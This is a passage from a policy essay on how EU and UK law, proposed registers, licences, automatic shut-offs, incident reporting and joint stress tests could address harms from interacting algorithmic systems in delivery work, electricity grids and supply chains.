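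A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use is on a list in the Act. The list includes safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. It also covers systems that allocate work based on people's behaviour or personal characteristics, and systems that public authorities use to decide who can receive essential benefits and services.

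The likely results for systems like those in earlier examples are:

| System | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that divides a grocery chain's stock between towns | No | Food distribution is not on the list |
| Software that plans van routes by distance and traffic | No | It neither controls road traffic nor assesses drivers |
| An app that assigns orders to riders according to their past speed | Yes | It allocates work by individual behaviour |
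| AI that keeps an electricity network within safe limits | Yes | It is a safety component of the electricity supply |
| Agents that set petrol prices | No | Ordinary retail pricing is not on the list |

A small change can move a system into the high-risk group. If the route planner starts giving the hardest routes to drivers who finished fastest last month, it is allocating work by individual behaviour.

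The grocery chain's software may not count as AI under the Act, because the European Commission's guidelines from February 2025 exclude some systems based on long-established optimisation methods. A classical solver that left the town short of food could therefore fall outside the Act, while an AI agent that made the same mistake would fall inside it, though probably not in the high-risk group.

There is a reasonable case for leaving such software out, because almost none of the quantities that a grocery chain's software sets each night could seriously hurt anyone. Where a shortage would be dangerous, a rule about the result may be more useful than a rule about the software. EU medicines law, for example, already requires manufacturers and distributors to ensure appropriate and continued supplies to pharmacies, within the limits of their responsibilities. That duty applies whether a solver,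 an AI agent or a clerk diverts the medicine.

The Act is also poorly suited to collective effects, because it assesses each system by its intended use. Chargers acting together can cause such effects even when each one works as intended.

The EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

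### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive is more relevant to the problem of delivery deadlines. It covers digital platforms that organise people's work, such as food-delivery apps. Platforms must explain their automated systems to workers, and a human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how decisions made or supported by these systems affect workers.

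The directive also requires platforms to assess whether their systems create risks of accidents or stress, and forbids systems that put "undue pressure" on platform workers. These rules would cover a deadline that riders can meet only by breaking traffic laws, whether a manager chose it or the software learned it. But the safety provisions protect only people in an employment relationship, though the directive makes it easier for riders to prove that they are employees.

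A review every two years may also be too slow. The cuts in Chinese delivery deadlines described earlier took about two years, so a platform could carry out one review before similar cuts began and the next after they had ended.

Member states have until 2 December 2026, about eight weeks from now, to put the directive into national law, so it is too early to count how many have met the deadline. Some countries already had related rules. For example, a 2021 Spanish law requires companies to tell workers' representatives how algorithms affect working conditions.

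### Registers, licences and automatic shut-offs

None of these laws requires anyone to examine how one company's stock software affects another's. Chiodo and Müller propose three ways to fill such gaps: a register of important algorithmic systems, licences for the people or companies that develop and use them, and automatic shut-offs when a system starts to behave erratically. They describe their work as an early concept paper.

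They argue for partial measures by counting pairs of systems. If any two systems can interact, N systems form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so dealing with half of the systems leaves only about a quarter of the pairs, and dealing with 70% leaves about 9%. On this view, a register of government systems alone could be worthwhile, even if those systems made up only a tenth of the total.

A limit on individual programs can prevent harm that comes from two programs interacting. Chiodo and Müller describe two Amazon booksellers who, in 2011, used programs that reset their prices once a day. One program charged 0.9963 times its rival's price and the other charged 1.270589 times, so prices rose by nearly 27% a day until a book about flies cost more than $23 million. A price cap of $1,000 in either program would have stopped the rise.

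The calculation is less helpful when the harm comes from many systems acting at the same time. The seven vans at the charging depot form 21 pairs. If three of the companies fix their software, the other four vans form only six pairs, 71% fewer, but all four can still request the two chargers at once.

Registering a system also doesn't change how it behaves. If forty retailers each report that their software maximises expected profit, a regulator learns very little. The regulator could see that thirty of those retailers rely on the same forecasts if the register also listed each system's supplier and the data it uses.

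Companies would object that such entries reveal trade secrets. Chiodo and Müller reply that a register can be useful without revealing exactly how a system works. For example, it would help just to know which cars on a road drive themselves. They would limit the cost by registering only the largest or riskiest systems, so small firms could consult the register without having to join it.

Chiodo and Müller want licences to apply more widely, because they expect the cost to be low and the required training to prevent some mistakes. This argument is doubtful for simple software. A shopkeeper's spreadsheet that reorders milk is also an algorithm, and licensing its author would have only a tiny benefit. Chiodo and Müller leave open where the threshold for requiring a licence should be.

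Britain plans a narrower licence for companies that remotely control home appliances such as chargers and heat pumps. The UK Government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* response on load control, updated in August 2026, says applications should open in March 2027 and companies will need the licence from March 2028. *Smart Secure Electricity Systems*, from the energy regulator Ofgem, lists the aims as consumer protection, cyber security and grid stability.

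However, the government also plans to exempt companies that control appliances for the customer's benefit and not as a service to grid operators or electricity traders. A company that moves its customers' charging to the cheapest hours might qualify, depending on the final wording. But when many companies do this, their customers' chargers start at the same time.

Automatic shut-offs can act quickly. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes. Chiodo and Müller suggest that a shut-off triggered by trading of more than $1 million a minute could have saved the company. But Knight was one of the largest share traders in the United States and normally traded more than $50 million a minute, so that limit would have stopped it on any ordinary morning. A useful limit has to reflect what is normal for each company, so a regulator could require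 companies to have one but would struggle to choose the number.

Shutting off a system can also spread a problem. If a supplier's ordering software stops, its customers may turn to other suppliers and overload them. Any rule for supply chains would therefore need to specify what happens to essential deliveries while the software is off.

### Shared incident reports and joint stress tests

A single company often can't tell whether its shortage is part of a larger pattern. If twenty retailers reported that deliveries of the same medicine had fallen, and named the software they used, an investigator could look for a common cause. Companies have few duties to share data on chargers, however, and National Grid ESO's report warns that a fault in one manufacturer's model would therefore be "impossible to diagnose".

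The AI Act will require reports of serious incidents, but only for high-risk systems and only for harms such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so a half-empty shop would not count. NASA's reporting scheme for aviation is broader. Since 1976, it has collected voluntary, confidential safety reports from pilots and others, and removed identifying details before sharing them. Companies might be more willing to report under such a scheme, but voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

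Joint stress tests are meant to find problems before they happen. Suppose three retailers each plan to buy 60 extra pallets from the same backup supplier if their main one fails, but the backup can provide only 100. Each plan looks sound when its owner tests it alone. If all three send their planned orders to a coordinator, it can see that they add up to 180. The retailers can then revise their plans and resubmit them.

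The Bank of England ran a similar exercise for financial markets in 2023 and 2024. About 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms described how they would respond to the same shock. The Bank worked out the combined effect and asked the firms to respond again. This avoids a weakness of tests within one company, where the company has to guess how everyone else will react. Test scenarios for a supply chain could come from work such as that of Darius and colleagues, who describe how trading agents might herd in an electricity market. Their scenarios are hypothetical.

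Such a test would require money and staff time, and an annual test could miss changes in software that is updated every month. It would be easiest to justify for goods such as medicines, because shortages of them can kill people. It would not have to expose trade secrets, because each company would send the coordinator its planned orders, not its software.

The risk of collusion is harder to remove. Retailers that know each other's planned orders can guess who will be short of stock and raise their prices. Publishing only the total doesn't help if there are two retailers, because each can subtract its own order. American competition authorities addressed this in a guideline for sharing healthcare data, which generally protected surveys run by a third party if the data were more than three months old and came from at least five providers, none of which accounted for more than a quarter of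 any figure. They withdrew it in 2023, partly because modern software may be able to extract more from such data. Three-month-old figures would also be useless for stopping a shortage that began last week. It would be safer for a public body to see current orders and tell companies only that their combined plans exceed supply, though even that warning could prompt some of them to buy early.

The last objection is that no authority sees a whole supply chain. A shop in France may depend on a factory in Vietnam and a software company in California, and no regulator can demand records from all three. International agreements could help but would take years.

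Yet the charger rule works without anyone seeing the whole grid, because each device follows a simple instruction that makes the collective result less dangerous. Suppliers could likewise ration in a shortage according to past purchases instead of current orders, as Lee and colleagues recommended in their work on the bullwhip effect. If two retailers have always bought equal amounts and the supplier has 100 cases, each gets 50, whether it orders 60 or 90. Neither gains by exaggerating its order, so the rule doesn't reward software that learns to exaggerate.

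Such a rule would still need exceptions. A growing shop would get too little, and so would a town whose past purchases were low because its deliveries had already been cut.
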